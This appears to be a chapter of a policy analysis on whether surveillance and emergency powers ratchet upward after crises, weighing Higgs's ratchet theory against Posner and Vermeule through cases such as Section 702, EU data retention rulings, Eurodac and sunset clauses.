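In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, the economic historian Higgs (2009) argues that most ambitious proposals stall in normal times because each has organised opponents. In a crisis, a frightened public demands that the government do something, and officials revive old plans. He describes the Patriot Act as mostly a collection of provisions that the Department of Justice had long wanted. An agency has good reason to keep a list of powers it wants, since a new power can bring it staff, money and successful cases, while other people lose privacy.

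Higgs divides each episode into five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Retrenchment reverses only part of the expansion, so the government ends up larger than if its earlier growth had continued, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. Some emergency agencies and laws survive, court rulings made in the crisis remain as precedents, and the public becomes used to a more active state.

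The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, reply that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism that lets powers grow but stops them from shrinking. They also find it implausible that people would keep agreeing to emergency measures without considering the permanent effects. They argue that changes in technology and population explain the long growth of executive power better than repeated emergencies do, and that believers in the ratchet ignore opposite trends, such as the growth of individual rights. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) accepted that emergencies widen what is politically possible, but said the results are often good. Their examples include the emancipation of American slaves during the Civil War and social security during the Depression.

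Legislatures do not always grant a government all the powers it requests in a crisis. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, examined three laws that followed terrorist attacks and found that each gave the executive substantially less than it had requested. After September 2001, the Bush administration wanted to detain foreigners indefinitely on security grounds without judicial review, but Congress allowed seven days and added a right to go to court. These cases are good evidence of how far powers rise in an emergency, but they provide little evidence of whether powers fall afterwards, which is the disputed part of the ratchet theory.

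Surveillance powers can plausibly widen more easily than they shrink. Because of the sunk costs Volokh describes, extending an existing system is cheap, while closing it recovers little of the money spent. A politician who votes to close it also risks blame for the next attack. Secrecy also makes repeal less likely, because legislators cannot repeal a programme they have never heard of. These pressures make cuts to surveillance less likely but do not rule them out.

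Legal limits on the use of personal data can be lifted in a crisis and later restored, as happened with the American census. The law required the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. The next year, the bureau gave the Treasury, which ran the Secret Service, the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The protection returned in 1947.

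VORTEX's *The Cliquet Effect and Antiterrorism Legislation* (2025) lists other reversals, including the repeal of Britain's Defence of the Realm Act after the First World War and the end of harsh security laws in Spain and South Africa. It took the end of a regime to remove the Spanish and South African laws. Britain's Parliament had already moved some of the wartime rules into ordinary law, which fits Higgs's incomplete retrenchment rather well. One of those rules, the afternoon closing of pubs, lasted in England until 1988.

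Higgs's ratchet theory is hard to test because nobody can observe how the government would have developed without the crisis. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs points out that changes in a government's scope and power, unlike changes in spending, don't leave a numerical record. If any surviving rule counts as confirmation, almost no repeal could refute the theory. The evidence supports a weaker version, in which wider powers tend to last but determined opponents can sometimes remove them.

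### Drift across the cases

| Case | What widened | Main driver | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish phone tapping | Power | An older, narrower law served as a precedent | No |
| Swedish cable interception | Use | Parliament and government relaxed safeguards in steps | No |
| American telegrams, 1945 to 1975 | Use | The NSA already had the copies | Yes |
| American delayed-notice searches | Use, within the original wording | Broad statute | No |
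| American phone records | Data | Secret legal interpretation | Yes |
| Section 702 | Use, then power | Stored messages were easy to search | Partly |
| British councils | Use, within the original wording | Broad statute | Yes |
| American bank reports | Power and data | New laws and inflation | Mostly not |
| BT's blocking system | Use | Adding a target cost little | No |
| Nuclear safeguards | Power and data, for nuclear work only | Inspectors had missed Iraq's programme | No, but states can decline the Protocol |
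| Chemical weapons inspections | Nothing outside the field | None | Not applicable |
| European message scanning | Power, if the proposals pass | Encryption hides the images | Undecided |
| American chip export controls | Power, if the bill passes | Smuggling through other countries | Undecided |

Emergencies directly caused few of these changes, which favours Posner and Vermeule's view. The September 2001 attacks led to several of the American powers, but the later widening came mostly from broad wording or from data agencies already held.

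The cases also differ in how useful the information is for other purposes. A phone record can help solve a murder, trace a tax evader or identify a journalist's source, so many officials have a reason to want it. A uranium particle from a centrifuge hall is useless to nearly all of them. This difference probably does more than inspectors' good intentions to explain why powers over phone records widened while nuclear safeguards stayed narrow. It also suggests that other agencies would be less interested in records of where AI chips are than in records of what people compute on them.

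### The cases nobody writes about

Famous examples are a poor guide to how often monitoring powers widen. Suppose that 20 of every 100 powers widen, and that journalists and scholars cover 80 per cent of those but only 5 per cent of the rest. Readers would hear of 16 powers that widened and four that did not, and would conclude that 80 per cent widen, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Most of the cases in the table became well known through a scandal or a fight in a legislature, so they can help explain why powers widen but not how often.

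Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. The phone records programme would have looked like a narrow power at any time before 2013.

In 2003, Volokh asked for studies of slippery slopes where slippage seemed plausible but did not happen. He also warned that it is usually very hard to show that one legal change caused another. Research on counterterrorism law has the same problem. The sociologist Shor (2017) notes that most case studies find that repression follows such laws, but that many cover too short a period to compare a state's conduct before and after.

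A wider comparison, *Does counterterrorist legislation hurt human rights practices?* (2016), used data on national laws from 1981 to 2009 and found little connection between counterterrorism laws and core human rights in most countries. In countries with a moderate level of repression, however, new laws were associated with more repression. Selection bias is a much smaller problem here because the data included countries where nothing got worse. But the study measured abuses such as state violence, so it could miss a government that reads everyone's messages without committing those abuses.

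Counting changes in legislation comes closer to a test of drift. Democratic Audit's *Have changes in counterterrorism legislation before and after 9/11 curtailed civil rights?* (2019) describes a dataset on Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and Britain from 1980 to 2013 that records whether each change extended or restricted the state's powers. This method would still miss the phone records programme, which grew through a new reading of an existing law. Nobody seems to have followed a complete set of monitoring powers, narrow and wide, and recorded how agencies used each one, so how often such powers drift is unknown.

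### Expiry dates

Expiry dates have a mixed record. *Anti-Terrorism Laws and Powers*, a survey of the G20 countries by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung 20 years after September 2001, found that many intrusions on privacy that democracies introduced as temporary had become permanent law. Vermeule recounts that House Republicans insisted on expiry dates in the Patriot Act over vehement White House objections. When those dates arrived, Congress made all but two of the expiring provisions permanent.

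Britain had better results with a limit that needed frequent renewal. In 2005 Tony Blair's government asked for power to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge. Parliament allowed 28, and that limit would lapse after a year unless Parliament extended it. In January 2011 a new government let it lapse, and the maximum went back to 14 days. This was a power to detain people, not to monitor them, but it suggests that repeated votes matter. A power with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each vote has only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five. With a single expiry date, opponents get one chance to end the power, usually while the memory of the attack that prompted it is still fresh.

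### Purpose limits in data law

European data protection law is meant to prevent drift into new uses by requiring organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not process it later in ways incompatible with them. Kornweitz objects that it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies with broad mandates can override the rule. Some scholars want to build the limits into police software, so that it stops and waits for a person when a new use seems incompatible. Kornweitz replies that stopping can also do harm, for instance to someone who needs the system to issue a document.

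Another weakness of purpose limits is that legislators can change them. The EU's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, Eurodac, began in 2003 to help decide which country should handle a person's claim. Since 2015 police have been able to search it for suspects in terrorism and other serious crimes, and a 2024 law added facial images and lowered the minimum age from 14 to six. The purpose limit restrained the officials who ran the database, but the EU made each of these changes openly, through new legislation.

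A German rule has held up better. Since 2005 lorries have paid a motorway toll through a system that records their journeys, and the statute forbids any other use of the data, including seizure by the police. When a lorry driver fired at hundreds of vehicles over several years, investigators could not use the toll data, so they set up their own number-plate readers and caught him in 2013. The ban was explicit, so officials had no room to reinterpret it. The police could still collect their own data, but they did so only for one investigation and along particular roads.

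### The EU Court of Justice

European judges and governments have long disagreed over phone and internet records. A 2006 EU directive made companies keep these records on all their customers for six months to two years. In April 2014 the EU Court of Justice struck it down as a disproportionate interference with privacy. Britain passed a replacement law that July, within days of introducing it. In December 2016 the court ruled that EU countries could not require general and indiscriminate retention to fight crime, but by then Britain had passed another law.

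The court later allowed exceptions. In October 2020 it let governments facing a serious threat to national security order general retention for a limited period and renew the order if the threat continued. France has since renewed its order year after year, so the exception works there much like a permanent rule. The court had previously allowed general retention of internet addresses only for serious crime and threats to security, but in April 2024 it let a French agency use them to identify people suspected of sharing pirated films and music, as long as companies kept different kinds of data strictly separate.

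The rulings still made a difference. Germany stopped enforcing its retention law in 2017, after a German court applied the European case law. Governments that want general retention must now justify it and meet conditions that did not exist in 2006.

Airline passenger records followed a similar course. In 2017 the court blocked a planned agreement to share them with Canada. In June 2022 it upheld an EU directive that makes airlines send passenger data to the authorities, but interpreted it much more narrowly than governments had. Governments could no longer keep every passenger's records for five years; after six months, they could keep only those of passengers with some objective link to terrorism or serious crime. They could not apply the directive to all flights within the EU unless they faced a real terrorist threat, and they could not use self-learning software to pick out suspects.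 That December, the EU's data protection authorities thought many countries were probably not complying.

### Single mandates and shared approval

Inspectorates with a single mandate have the best record of staying narrow. The nuclear and chemical agencies cannot arrest anyone and have no reason to investigate other crimes. They also depend on the cooperation of the governments they inspect, which would object if inspectors started looking for anything else. Their weak point is their reliance on member states for staff and equipment. In Iraq, the UN commission kept to its mandate, but American intelligence used the commission's monitoring system to eavesdrop.

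Requiring several parties to approve each use of a monitoring power has worked less well where the parties were not truly independent. From 1979 to 2012 the FISA court approved about 34,000 American surveillance applications and rejected 11. The court was less passive than those figures imply, since in one three-month period of 2013 it required substantial changes to about a quarter of applications. But it generally heard only the government's side, including when it approved the phone records programme. Apple's plan to require child-protection bodies under two governments to agree on each target might have been a better test, but Apple never used it.

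A 2015 reform allowed the FISA court to hear from outside lawyers. That year, one of them argued that FBI searches of intelligence data for evidence of ordinary crimes went far beyond the law's purpose, according to Oxford University Press. The judge disagreed and let the searches continue. Congress banned most such searches in 2024.
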